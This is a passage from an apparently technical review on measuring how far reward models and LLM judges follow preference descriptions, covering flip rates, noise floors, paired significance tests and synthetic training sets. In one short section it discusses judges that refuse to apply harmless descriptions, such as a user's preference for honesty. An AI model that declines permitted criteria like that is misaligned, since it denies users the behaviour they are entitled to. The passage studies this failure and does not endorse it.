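The flip rate is less informative than it seems when accuracy is this low. A model that is right on 53% of UF-P-2 has learned almost nothing general about the users. Most of its correct verdicts come from luck or its default preference, so there is no reason for them to change when the labels do. The flip rate would be much more informative for a model that predicted new choices well, because the tester would know that the model had learned something real from the history and could investigate what it was.

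The models were also tiny by current standards, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and all the users were simulated. UF-P-2 has only two users, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who prefers the more honest one. Some of the altered histories had only some of their labels reversed, which a small model could easily miss.

Wang and colleagues added an instruction, in both training and testing, that explained what the labels "chosen" and "rejected" meant, but it didn't reliably help. The Qwen model's flip rate rose slightly on UF-P-2, from 6.83% to 8.98%, but fell on UF-P-4, from 20.82% to 8.17%. Small size alone can't be the obstacle, because the same models reached an average flip rate of 77.81% with a training method that writes the direction of each past choice into the model's weights.

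In *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* (2025), Jin, Li and colleagues tested larger models on synthetic data in which either answer could be right, depending on the user's earlier feedback, so a good default preference didn't help. Models without special training struggled to infer preferences from the feedback, both when judging answers and when writing them. Fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better, and Jin and colleagues call fine-tuning "almost necessary". Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, so fine-tuning isn't always sufficient. The difference between the two studies' results could come from model size or training data.

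### When a judge should not follow the description

Developers may want a reward model to ignore some descriptions. If someone wrote a criterion that rewards incorrect drug doses, by mistake or on purpose, and used it to train a medical chatbot, a fully responsive reward model would train the chatbot to give dangerous advice, while one that kept preferring correct doses would limit the damage. A milder version of the problem arises when a user profile describes someone who believes a false claim, because a responsive model may favour answers that confirm it.

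The best-known tests avoid this conflict. Pitis and colleagues left prompts with an explicitly correct answer out of their reversal data, and Jia and colleagues excluded requests that needed technical accuracy. High scores on those sets show that a model can follow different tastes, but they don't show what it does when a description favors a false answer.

A judge can score an answer highly under a strange criterion without endorsing it. A developer might, for instance, need a judge that can find bad answers to train a filter. Lee and colleagues argue that a judge with a reference answer should follow the reference even when it looks wrong, because facts change and the reference may be more recent than the judge's training. For example, if an officeholder has been replaced since then, a judge that relies on its training data will mark the correct name wrong.

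Their results give some support to both positions. The judges deferred more to the references on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones, which is sensible if the aim is to protect the truth. But they also followed altered references that matched their own mistakes. Some of these "mistakes" were debatable. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, the dataset has "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism". The judges favored what they had already learned, which is usually but not always true.

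Concerns about safety and accuracy don't justify most of the failures above. The negative criterion has a harmless stated purpose, collecting bad examples, yet UltraRM still kept about nine in ten of its verdicts on Chatbot Arena. A user's preference for honesty over helpfulness is also harmless, so there was no reason for Wang and colleagues' models to refuse it.

A tester can distinguish refusal from insensitivity by using two sets of descriptions that contradict the judge's default preferences, with those preferences about equally strong in both sets. One set would ask for harmless things, such as a shorter or sillier answer, and the other for harmful or false answers. A judge that is refusing should change its verdicts on the first set but not the second, while a judge that changes them on neither is not responding to the descriptions.

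A scalar reward model outputs only a number, so a developer can't tell from the score whether the model applied the description or overrode it. This is a problem even when overriding the description is justified. A developer who wants some descriptions refused could screen them before scoring, and then expect the reward model to follow every description that passes.

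## Turning changed verdicts into a measurement

Opposing two descriptions, swapping profiles and reversing labels each produce a list of verdicts, some of which changed. Researchers summarize these lists with different formulas, which can make the same model look more or less responsive. The summary also means little until the tester knows how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

### One audit worked through

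Suppose a tester runs a reward model on 400 reversal pairs, with both descriptions for each, and sorts the pairs by outcome.

| Outcome | Pairs | Share | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under both descriptions | 180 | R = 45% | 360 of 360 |
| Same verdict under both | 200 | S = 50% | 200 of 400 |
| Wrong under both | 20 | W = 5% | 0 of 40 |
| All pairs | 400 | 100% | 560 of 800 |

Accuracy is 560/800, or 70%. The verdict changed on the 180 pairs the model got right under both descriptions and the 20 it got wrong under both, so the flip rate is (180 + 20)/400 = 50%. On the other 200 pairs, the model picked the same answer under both descriptions, so something other than the description determined the verdict.

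Neither flip rate nor accuracy is enough on its own. A judge that picked answers at random would also have a flip rate of about 50%, with a quarter of the pairs right under both descriptions and a quarter wrong under both. A model with 70% accuracy across 400 pairs could have a flip rate anywhere from 40% (160 pairs right under both, none wrong under both) to 100% (280 right under both, 120 wrong under both).

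The 20 pairs that the model judged wrongly under both descriptions give a rough estimate of how often it guesses. About a quarter of guessed pairs will be wrong under both, so 20 such pairs suggest about 80 guessed pairs. Another 20 of the 80 would be right under both by luck, and the other 40 would get the same verdict twice. That leaves 160 pairs on which the model applied the descriptions and 160 on which it followed its default preference. The estimate fails if the model systematically misreads some descriptions, because those errors aren't guesses.

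### Four measures and the questions they answer

| Measure | Formula | In the audit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | R + W | 50% | Does the verdict change at all? |
| Share right under both | R | 45% | Does it change in the right direction? |
| Shift in margin | m(z1) − m(z2) | needs scores | Does the description favour the right answer, even if the verdict stays the same? |
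| True minus mismatched accuracy | A(true) − A(mismatched) | 40 points | Does the content of this particular description matter? |

*A model that ignores descriptions gets zero on all four.*

In the third row, m(z) is the margin of answer y1 over answer y2 under description z, and y1 is the right answer under z1. A positive shift is therefore in the right direction. The two margins can also be split into a default and an effect:

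default = [ m(z1) + m(z2) ] / 2,  effect = [ m(z1) − m(z2) ] / 2.

The verdict changes only if the effect is larger in absolute value than the default. In the earlier interest-rate example, the weaker interaction gave margins of 1.2 and 0.4, so the default was 0.8 and the effect was 0.4. That case would not count toward the flip rate, although the description moved the scores in the right direction. With the stronger interaction, the margins were 2.0 and −0.4. The default was still 0.8, but the effect was 1.2, so the verdict changed.

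Margins from different models are not directly comparable, because doubling every score doubles the shift in margin without changing any verdict. Dividing the shift by the typical size of the model's margins without a description makes the comparison fairer. *DynaCF* (2026) adds the shift to a weighted flip rate to get a single score, but it measures sensitivity to surface features such as formatting, where any response is unwanted. For descriptions, it is better to report the two separately, because a single score can hide the fact that a model has large shifts but few flips.

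The last measure requires a second run with mismatched profiles, except on complete reversal pairs, where the opposite description can serve as the mismatched one. Every verdict that is right for one description is wrong for the other, so accuracy with the opposite description is 1 − A, and the difference between the two accuracies is 2A − 1. In the audit, this is 70% minus 30%, or 40 percentage points.

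None of these measures shows whether the result matches the real person, unless the labels are that person's own choices.

Published flip rates often use narrower definitions. Wang and colleagues count only verdicts that were initially right, and only altered histories that should reverse them, so every flip they count is in the right direction. In the audit, 560 verdicts are initially right, and 360 of those change when the other description replaces the first. Their formula would therefore give 64%, compared with a plain flip rate of 50%.

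A flip rate that ignores direction can also make a judge look more responsive than it is. In the experiment where Bagaria and colleagues kept the medical criterion and swapped an answer meant to satisfy it for one meant to violate it, the judge's verdict changed on 55.6% of 493 pairs. It changed in the right direction on 37.7% of pairs and in the wrong direction on 17.8%. Unrelated verdicts with the same overall pass rates would have produced about 36% and 16%, so the judge's two verdicts on a pair were almost unrelated. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) make the same objection to flip rates in tests of whether a model abandons its answer when a user disagrees, because a single rate counts corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers alike.

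### How many verdicts can stay the same at a given accuracy

Most papers report only accuracy, but on complete reversal pairs that is enough to limit the share of unchanged verdicts. A pair with the same verdict under both descriptions contributes one error out of two, and a pair that is wrong under both contributes two out of two. The error rate is therefore

1 − A = S/2 + W,

which gives

S = 2(1 − A) − 2W ≤ 2(1 − A).

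In the audit, the bound is 60% and the true share is 50%. The 10-point difference is twice the 5% of pairs that the model judged wrongly under both descriptions.

Pitis and colleagues published accuracy for Mistral RM and for the version they trained on reversal pairs, which gives these limits:

| Model and description | Accuracy | Largest possible share of unchanged verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral RM, scenario | 74.9% | 50.2% |
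| Mistral RM, criterion | 86.7% | 26.6% |
| Tuned version, scenario | 96.2% | 7.6% |
| Tuned version, criterion | 98.5% | 3.0% |

An accuracy of 74.9% could come from a model that followed the scenario on only half the pairs and ignored it on the other half, giving the same verdict under both scenarios. The true share of unchanged verdicts could be as low as zero, but then the model would have to be wrong under both scenarios on a quarter of the pairs. That seems unlikely for a model that does so well with criteria, so the true share is probably closer to half than to zero.

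These limits have some sampling error. If the published scores come from one randomly drawn item per pair, as the spread of the blind scores suggests, the 26.6% is uncertain by about 4 points either way and the 50.2% by about 5. The bound applies only to reversal pairs.

### Finding the noise floor

The noise floor is the flip rate when nothing relevant has changed. Part of it arises because a prompted judge, unlike a scalar reward model, may give different verdicts on identical input, even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical comparisons at this setting. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%.

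Verdicts usually change more often between identical runs at higher temperatures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 2.8% at temperature 0 and 13.3% at temperature 1, while GPT-4.1-mini's was 7.9% and 13.9%. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of software agents, found that 6% to 9% of verdicts changed between identical runs at temperature 0.7. Several changes to the judges' visual input had effects no larger than that, and without the repeated runs it would have been easy to mistake them for real effects.

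Noise also depends on the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's instability was concentrated in a minority of comparisons, where its verdicts flipped about 40% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the instability of Qwen3-4B's verdicts on single pairs at about 0.13 for an easy set and 0.38 for a hard one, and temperature had little effect. A noise floor from another benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for one measured on the audit's own pairs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

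Rewording the description without changing its meaning gives a second estimate, and it works for scalar models too. For example, "Keep it brief" and "a short answer is best" should produce the same verdicts. The wording around the description can also change verdicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that moving the same text into a different request format changed 4.5% to 5.5% of the median model's verdicts.

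For pairwise judges, the order of the answers can be the largest source of noise. Order can change verdicts even when the average bias toward one position is small. In the pilot study by Hong and colleagues, 9.3% of verdicts changed with the order, although the average bias was only 0.028 on a probability scale. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) found that swapping the order reversed 60.9% of the model qwen3.5's verdicts on edited images, compared with 10.5% when the same query was repeated. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. Because these results differ so much, a tester has to measure the effect of order on the specific judge being used.

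A practical procedure is to average over both orders in every run and use the flip rate between paraphrases as the floor, since that rate already includes any variation between runs. If the audited model changed 6% of its verdicts between paraphrases, its 50% flip rate between opposed descriptions would clearly show a response to the description, while a rate of 9% would be hard to interpret.

Some published effects are close to such a floor. In Hong and colleagues' test of technical proficiency, an estimated 11% of verdicts changed, barely more than the 9.3% that changed with answer order in their pilot. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, however.

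### Averaging over both orders

Let p_ab be the probability a judge gives to answer a when a comes first, and p_ba the probability it gives to answer b when b comes first. Hong and colleagues combine them as

p = ( p_ab + 1 − p_ba ) / 2,

which is the average probability of answer a over the two orders. Suppose p_ab is 0.70 and p_ba is 0.60. The judge picks whichever answer comes first, so its verdict changes with the order. Its average probability for a is (0.70 + 0.40)/2 = 0.55, a slight preference for a.

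*The Format is the Filter* (2026) shows why this works. It puts verdicts on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour the answer in the first position. If q is the preference for answer a and b is the preference for the first position, the verdict is q + b when a comes first and −q + b when it comes second. Half the difference between the two verdicts is q, and half the sum is b. This assumes the position effect is the same size in both orders, which may not be true near the ends of the scale because verdicts can't go past them.

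A judge that returns only a letter gives no probabilities to average across the two presentation orders. One common rule keeps a pair only if the judge picks the same response in both orders, and drops the rest. Dropping pairs is risky when measuring responsiveness, because the dropped pairs tend to be close calls, where a description can most easily change the verdict. Counting a disagreement between orders as a tie worth half a point keeps all the pairs in the test.

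### Testing whether a difference is more than chance

Earlier sections used McNemar's test to compare verdicts with and without a description. The test works equally well for comparing verdicts under a true profile with verdicts under a mismatched one. The table shows invented results for 258 pairs.

| | Right with mismatched profile | Wrong with mismatched profile |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with true profile** | 170 | b = 25 |
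| **Wrong with true profile** | c = 14 | 49 |

Accuracy is 195/258 = 75.6% with the true profile and 184/258 = 71.3% with the mismatched one, a difference of 4.3 points. The 219 pairs with the same result in both runs don't affect the test. Of the other 39, the discordant pairs, 25 are correct only with the true profile and 14 only with the mismatched one. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time, so these results are only weak evidence that the true profile helps. A p-value below 0.05 would require a split of at least 27 to 12.

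In the audit of 400 reversal pairs, the equivalent comparison is between the 180 pairs the model got right under both descriptions and the 20 it got wrong under both. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

Before running such a test, it is worth working out how small an effect it could find. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real effect of the given size four times out of five. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for small effects, simplifies to

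smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.80 × √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the share that is discordant. If d is 15%, the results are:

| Pairs (n) | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 200 | 7.7 points |
| 258 | 6.8 |
| 800 | 3.8 |
| 3,000 | 2.0 |

A test with 258 pairs can reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. Hong and colleagues' test of technical proficiency used 258 pairs. Even if only 11% of those pairs were discordant, the smallest reliably detectable change would be 5.7 points, well above the 2.3 points they found.

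On a small test set, the difference between two methods can also have the wrong sign. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, drew random subsets of 200 questions from a set of 900 about long videos. In 35.8% of the subsets, a small overall difference between two methods changed sign. The four groups in URM-Bench have 200 pairs each, so a difference of 2 or 3 points within one group is not worth explaining.

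The number of discordant pairs matters more than the total. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, calculates that about 30 discordant pairs are enough to detect a true three-to-one split. A tester with 1,000 pairs may have fewer than 30 discordant ones if the model rarely changes its verdict.

Adding more pairs is the most dependable way to detect smaller differences, but repeated runs also help if the judge is noisy. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Repetition doesn't help with a scalar reward model, because it returns the same score each time.

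Many power calculators expect two independent samples, and Kotawala shows that a common way of adapting their output to paired data gives about half the required number of pairs. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3 between the two sets of results, three of the five formulas and tools he checked led to 515 pairs instead of the correct 1,028.

To show that a placebo had no effect, the tester should choose the largest difference that would be unimportant, say 2 points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and +2 points. A large p-value can't show this. Lin uses this approach with a limit of 5 points. If 15% of pairs are discordant, a limit of 2 points requires well over a thousand pairs, even when the placebo does nothing.

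### From results to a diagnosis

Combining the measures helps narrow down what is wrong with a model, though no single measure is enough to identify it. "Above the floor" in the table means clearly higher than the flip rate between paraphrases.

| Pattern of results | Most likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Flip rate at the floor, margins unchanged | The model ignores the description, or the description moves both scores equally |
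| Flip rate at the floor, margins shift the right way | The model uses the description, but too weakly to overcome its default preference |
| Flip rate above the floor, as many pairs wrong under both as right under both | The model reacts to the text but not to its meaning |
| Flip rate above the floor, more pairs wrong under both than right under both | The model applies the description backwards, perhaps because it misreads the scale |
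| Most pairs right under both with criteria, far fewer with scenarios or profiles | The model applies stated preferences but has trouble inferring unstated ones |
| True profile beats no profile, but a placebo does equally well | The gain comes from the presence of text |
| True profile beats a random one, but not one matched on topic | The model uses the subjects in the profile, not the tastes |
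| True profile beats a matched one, and a reversed profile does worse than none | The model applies the tastes in the profile |
| Most pairs right under both, but no gain in predicting real users' choices | The model follows descriptions, but these descriptions don't capture what the users want |

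## Training on many synthetic preference descriptions

If a reward model ignores its description, the most likely reason is that it could fit its training data without using the description. Several groups have tried to change this by having language models write many preference descriptions and answers to suit them. Their results suggest that the number of descriptions matters less than how the data combine descriptions with answers.

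### What the training data must contain

The four rows below are training examples for the question "What is an interest rate?"

| Row | Description | First answer | Second answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep it brief | Short and clear | Long and muddled | First |
| 2 | Write for a beginner | Short and clear | Long and muddled | First |
| 3 | Keep it brief | Short and clear | Long and clear | First |
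| 4 | Go into detail | Short and clear | Long and clear | Second |

A model can get rows 1 and 2 right by learning that clear answers beat muddled ones. The description changes between the two rows but the preferred answer doesn't, so using the description doesn't improve the model's accuracy on them. Rows 3 and 4 contain the same two answers with opposite labels, so a model that ignores the description must get one of those rows wrong.

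The training loss shows the same thing. As in the audit, let d be the default and e the effect of the description, so that the margin of the first answer over the second is d + e under one description and d − e under the other. The loss on a row is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The totals are

rows 1 and 2: −log σ(d + e) − log σ(d − e),

rows 3 and 4: −log σ(e + d) − log σ(e − d).

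For any value of d, the first total is lowest when e is zero. With a default of 2, the average loss on rows 1 and 2 is 0.13 if the description has no effect and 0.18 if it has an effect of 1, so training on these rows slightly discourages the model from using the description. On rows 3 and 4, the roles of d and e are swapped. If the description has no effect, the average loss is 1.13 with a default of 2 and at least 0.69 with any default. With a default of 0 and an effect of 2, it is 0.13.

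In practice, it is enough to meet a weaker condition, in which each pair of answers appears only once and is given one of the two descriptions at random, with equal probability. The model still can't predict the label from the answers alone, so it must either use the description or memorize individual pairs. Memorizing doesn't help with new pairs, and the model has little chance to memorize pairs it sees only once.

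### From 107 values to 197,000 system messages

Lee and colleagues, who made Multifaceted Bench, built a much larger training set, the Multifaceted Collection, in a similar way. They wrote 107 values by hand, such as "formal" or "step-by-step", within four dimensions: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. They also gathered 65,653 instructions from existing datasets. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo generated three new sets of preferences, with one preference per dimension, using some of the handwritten values as examples. It then turned each set into a system message of about a paragraph and wrote an answer to suit that message.

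One instruction is to write a Python function that reports which of two strings is longer. A system message for it describes a programming mentor who gives code immediately, assumes basic knowledge and presents several solutions. The matching answer contains two versions of the function.

The finished collection has 196,956 distinct system messages and 797,904 distinct values. Both counts are based on wording, and many of the values mean nearly the same thing. For example, "Familiar with basic programming structures" and "Familiar with basic java syntax but new to algorithms" count as two values. For training a reward model, it matters more that the three messages for each instruction differ from each other. Their wording does differ, with an average overlap of about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

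Lee and colleagues checked the messages with other language models. Llama 3.1 8B gave 68.8% of a sample at least 4 out of 5 for relevance and specificity, and a safety classifier passed 99.2% of the collection. These checks don't show whether the answers follow the messages. If the training set has the same fault as Multifaceted Bench, about a quarter of its preferred answers don't follow their messages, and there is little reason to think those answers are better than the rejected ones.

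To make pairs, Lee and colleagues picked one of the three system messages for each instruction. They used the answer written for that message as the preferred one and an answer written for another message as the rejected one. (The paper's appendix describes using both of the other answers.) The same model wrote all three answers in the same way, so if the message was chosen at random, the pairs meet the weaker condition, and a reward model can't identify the preferred answer without the system message.

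### How Lee and colleagues trained and tested their reward model

Their reward model, Janus-RM, started from Janus, a 7-billion-parameter language model that they had trained for one pass through the collection to write its answers. They then replaced the part of the network that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. Janus had already been trained on every answer together with its own system message, which may have made the matching easier to learn.

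Lee and colleagues then trained the model in two stages, both with the Bradley–Terry loss. The first stage used the pairs from the collection. The second used ordinary helpfulness comparisons, 72% of them from one large public dataset, to stop the model from rewarding answers that paraphrased the system message. As in rows 1 and 2, the preferred answer in these comparisons doesn't depend on a description of the user's tastes. The second stage probably strengthened the default preference and could have weakened the effect of the description, but Lee and colleagues don't report how the model responded to system messages before and after it.

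They tested Janus-RM with best-of-64 sampling on Multifaceted Bench. A version of Janus wrote 64 answers to each item, Janus-RM chose one, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the chosen answer from 1 to 5 on how well it met each of the four preferences in the system message. Selection raised the average grade from 4.14 to 4.28, and from 4.24 to 4.31 for a stronger version of Janus. The first version improved by 0.24 on items derived from one benchmark but didn't improve at all on items derived from another.

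Lee and colleagues conclude that the reward model can distinguish between different values in answers. The gain is weak evidence for this, because all 64 answers came from a model that had been given the right system message. Some will have been careless or incomplete, and a reward model that rejected those for poor quality, regardless of the system message, would also have raised the grades. Lee and colleagues also ran a test without system messages, but they removed the messages from the models writing the answers, not from the reward model.

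Multifaceted Bench has up to three system messages per prompt, so the experiment could isolate the effect of the message by having Janus-RM choose from the same 64 answers with one of the other messages as input. If the average grade still rose to about 4.28, Janus-RM would be selecting for general quality.

### Training on reversal pairs

Pitis and colleagues provide much clearer evidence, because they tested their reward model on pairs that a blind model can't solve. They started from Mistral RM, an existing scalar reward model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it once through about 34,000 examples:

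- 10,167 reversal items with a criterion
- 10,167 reversal items with a scenario
- 13,333 ordinary comparisons from UltraFeedback.

For each reversal pair, they randomly drew one of the two criteria and one of the two scenarios. If the draws were independent, each answer pair appeared twice, with opposite labels in about half the cases and the same label in the rest. Either way, a model could not predict the winner from the answers alone.

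The ordinary comparisons had no description, so each received one at random from a list of 16, some bland, such as "Overall quality", and others empty, such as "N/A". These examples train the model to judge general quality when the description contains no real preference. Without them, the loss on the reversal pairs would push the model's default towards zero, and a reward model with no default would be useless for the many comparisons on which most people agree. The mixture seems to have prevented this. Without a description, the trained model agreed with votes on Chatbot Arena about as often as before training, and its accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 81.8% to 83.8%.

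On new prompts from the reversal data, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.5% with criteria and from 74.9% to 96.2% with scenarios. The error rate fell by a factor of about nine with criteria and between six and seven with scenarios. The trained model matches the labels about as often as the human checkers did, so the test can show almost no further improvement.

Those gains overstate what the model learned about descriptions in general. The same language model wrote the training and test items from the same instructions, and the reward model may have learned patterns in that model's writing, such as repeating words from the criterion in the matching answer. Multifaceted Bench is a better test because it has different prompts and much longer descriptions that were not used in training. Accuracy on it rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. If a perfect model would score about 88%, as the faulty answers suggest,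 training closed roughly half the gap to that score. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote this benchmark too.

The model also improved with user profiles, though it had trained only on criteria and scenarios. Its average agreement with the five invented users rose from 70.7% to 80.3%. The gains were largest for the two users whose tastes ran against the default, at 15.4 and 16.0 points, and smallest for the user who liked cultural aspects and scientific detail, at 3.1 points. This pattern would be expected if training made the description more influential relative to the default.

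The recipe also worked on a smaller model. A 2-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma improved from 76.1% to 96.8% with criteria and from 65.5% to 90.9% with scenarios. On Multifaceted Bench it improved from 59.7% to 68.1%, about where the larger model had started. As with the larger model, it gained much less on unfamiliar descriptions than on the kind it had trained on.

### Which training data made the difference

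Pitis and colleagues repeated the training with other mixtures. One used 40,000 examples from the Preference Collection, the training set that accompanies Preference Bench. Each prompt in the collection has a single criterion, so each answer pair has only one right answer, which makes it a natural comparison with the reversal data.

| Training data | Reversal pairs, criteria | Reversal pairs, scenarios | Preference Bench | Multifaceted Bench |
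|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mistral RM) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 91.5% | 67.9% |
| Preference Collection | 90.8% | 79.8% | 97.6%* | 64.1% |
| Preference Collection, Multifaceted Collection, UltraFeedback | 93.1% | 86.1% | 96.1%* | 84.7%* |
| Reversal pairs, UltraFeedback | 98.5%* | 96.2%* | 91.9% | 78.7% |
| All four | 98.3%* | 96.2%* | 96.5%* | 86.3%* |

*An asterisk marks a test whose own training set was part of the mixture.*

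After training on the Preference Collection alone, the model became nearly perfect on Preference Bench but got worse on Multifaceted Bench, where the answers are of similar quality and the system message determines which one is preferred. This is consistent with the argument from the four rows. But the same training raised accuracy on reversal pairs by 4 to 5 points, so the model did learn something from these criteria. One explanation is that the features of the preferred answer vary across prompts. A formal answer wins when the criterion is formality and an imaginative one wins when it is creativity, so the criterion helps somewhat in predicting the winner even if it never reverses a particular pair. The drop on Multifaceted Bench may also be partly due to format, since a short criterion looks very different from a paragraph describing a mentor.

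Replacing two-thirds of those examples with comparisons from the Multifaceted Collection and UltraFeedback improved results on reversal pairs by 2.3 points with criteria and 6.3 points with scenarios. The total stayed at about 40,000, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. The Multifaceted Collection is the more likely cause, because UltraFeedback has no real descriptions. Each of the two datasets with competing descriptions therefore seems to improve results on the other's test.

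The model trained on all four sources had the highest or nearly the highest score on each of these tests. It trained on about 60,000 examples, more than any of the others, so part of its advantage may come from the extra training.

### Training models to follow stated principles

Two projects from 2025 trained reward models on principles, criteria meant to apply to many prompts. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 of them by hand, about things like logic, tone and structure. They used 150 to train their model, RewardAnything, and kept the other 50 for their benchmark, RABench. A high score on RABench therefore requires a model to apply principles it hasn't trained on, although the same people wrote both sets.

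RewardAnything is a judge with 8 billion parameters that takes a list of answers, writes out its reasoning, scores each answer, and ranks them from best to worst. Yu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs, with labels from the consensus of four large language models. Rankings closer to the consensus earned a higher reward, and the penalty for a misplaced pair depended on how far apart the two answers were in quality.

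RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of the pairs in RABench correctly, compared with 71.3% for the model it was built from and 82.5% for the much larger GPT-4.1. A version trained and tested without principles scored 67.4%, so the principles added about 14 points. The score without principles is still well above chance, partly because each answer was generated to follow the principle in question. Yu and colleagues never ranked answers written for one principle under a different principle. Doing so would produce rows like 3 and 4 and would require more judgments but no new answers.

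The training method mattered as much as the data, so good descriptions and labels don't guarantee a responsive model, at least for judges of this kind. When Yu and colleagues trained the judge to imitate the correct rankings directly, without reinforcement learning, it scored 62.3%, 9 points worse than before any training, a drop they attribute to memorization. Skipping the written reasoning at test time lowered the finished model's score to 73.9%.

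The second project, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), took its principles from comments written by people. It was done at NVIDIA by a different group from the one that ran the label-swapping test. *RLBFF* started with about 40,000 prompts, each with two answers that annotators had commented on. A language model extracted the principles behind each comment, judged whether the answer satisfied them, and cited the words that supported its judgment. For example, a comment on corrected code might show that the code resolves the issue but lacks explanatory notes. Three people checked 126 of these extractions, and the majority agreed with 88.9% of them.

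Filtering reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, with 1,414 different wordings. More than half consist of one word, such as "clarity". The filter kept a principle only if the other annotators had mentioned something similar about the same answer. This makes the labels more reliable but removes most matters of individual taste. The filter also left an average of only 1.27 principles per comment, so answers that satisfy one principle and fail another are rare. A model learns the most about principles from such answers.

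Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to answer yes or no to whether an answer satisfies a principle. The score is

log P(yes) − log P(no),

so the model can grade an answer almost as fast as an ordinary scalar reward model.

PrincipleBench, built to test the new model, has 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, three annotators agreed that one answer satisfied a principle and the other did not. The new model scored 91.6%. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers, but without the principles, scored 89.5%, or about 10 fewer pairs correct. The two models were also trained on different kinds of labels, so even this small gain may not come from the principle.

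The benchmark covers seven principles, including accuracy, relevance and avoidance of repetition. Almost nobody wants an inaccurate or repetitive answer, so the default preference is nearly always right. RewardAnything, which Yu and colleagues had trained specifically to follow principles, scored only 73.5%. This score is hard to compare with those of scalar models because RewardAnything got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly with the responses in both orders, and on another benchmark its accuracy depended heavily on the order.

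The annotators judged answers on several faults, so the data underlying PrincipleBench may contain pairs where one answer is clearer and the other is more accurate. Selecting those would turn the benchmark into a set of reversal pairs with human labels.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the description. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests correctness, they first gave the model a principle chosen for each subject, then used "accuracy of information" for every subject. Overall accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.9%. The drop suggests that the model applies the principle it is given, though the results for individual subjects cast doubt on this.

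| Subject | Chosen principle | Accuracy with it | Accuracy with "accuracy of information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | accuracy | 74.0% | 70.1% |
| Reasoning | ethical compliance | 74.5% | 69.4% |
| Mathematics | correctness of answer | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| Coding | instruction compliance | 81.0% | 69.1% |

For knowledge questions, the two principles mean almost the same thing, yet accuracy differed by 3.9 points. For reasoning problems, accuracy was 5.1 points higher with "ethical compliance" than with "accuracy of information", although ethics has little to do with solving them. Either these differences are mostly noise, or the model is sensitive to wording in ways largely unrelated to meaning. Comparing paraphrases of each principle would show how large the noise floor is.

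### When the personalized answer always wins

Tao and colleagues built a training set to accompany their PersonaFeedback benchmark, but their method leaves an obvious shortcut open. GPT-4o-mini wrote the preferred answer to each question using a persona's profile, and the rejected answer was written without the profile. They made 10,000 pairs and trained two small reward models on them, with 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. They report that the training improved performance on personalized benchmarks.

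In this data, the preferred answer is always the one written for a particular person. A reward model can therefore learn to favor personalized writing regardless of whether it fits the given profile. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, an answer full of references to the user's love of steak could score higher than a plain list of recipes. The training pairs would not correct this error, because none of the rejected answers are personalized for someone else.

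The model may not even need to recognize personalization, since answers written from a profile probably tend to be longer. In the benchmark's easy pairs, the preferred answer was usually the more verbose one. Many of those pairs also compare a personalized answer with a more general one, so the shortcut that the training data allow would work there too. An improvement on the easy pairs therefore doesn't show that the model learned to use profiles.

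Tao and colleagues' training formula includes the query and the answers but not the persona. If they trained the models this way, the models could not have learned to match answers to personas. The formula may omit the persona for brevity, but even then the models could fit the training data without using it.

A better version would require no more generated answers. For each question, GPT-4o-mini would write one answer for persona A and one for persona B. Each answer would be preferred under its own persona's profile and rejected under the other, so each question would supply two training rows with opposite labels instead of one row. Someone would need to check that the two personas want different answers, and the scheme doesn't work for questions that only persona A would ask.

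The plain answer should also be the preferred one in some rows. A user's job and hobbies are irrelevant to most factual questions, and training data in which the personalized answer always wins would not teach a model this.

### Synthetic descriptions and real users

Training on synthetic preference descriptions makes reward models more responsive to such descriptions. Pitis and colleagues tested models against votes from Chatbot Arena and found that whether this training also helps them predict what real people prefer depends on where the description comes from.

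| Criterion given to the reward model | Mistral RM | After training on reversal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| Guessed from the prompt and answers | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| Written with knowledge of the vote | 85.9% | 90.9% |

The trained model made better use of the criterion than the original did when the criterion reflected the vote, but it did no better, and possibly slightly worse, when GPT-4 Turbo had to guess.

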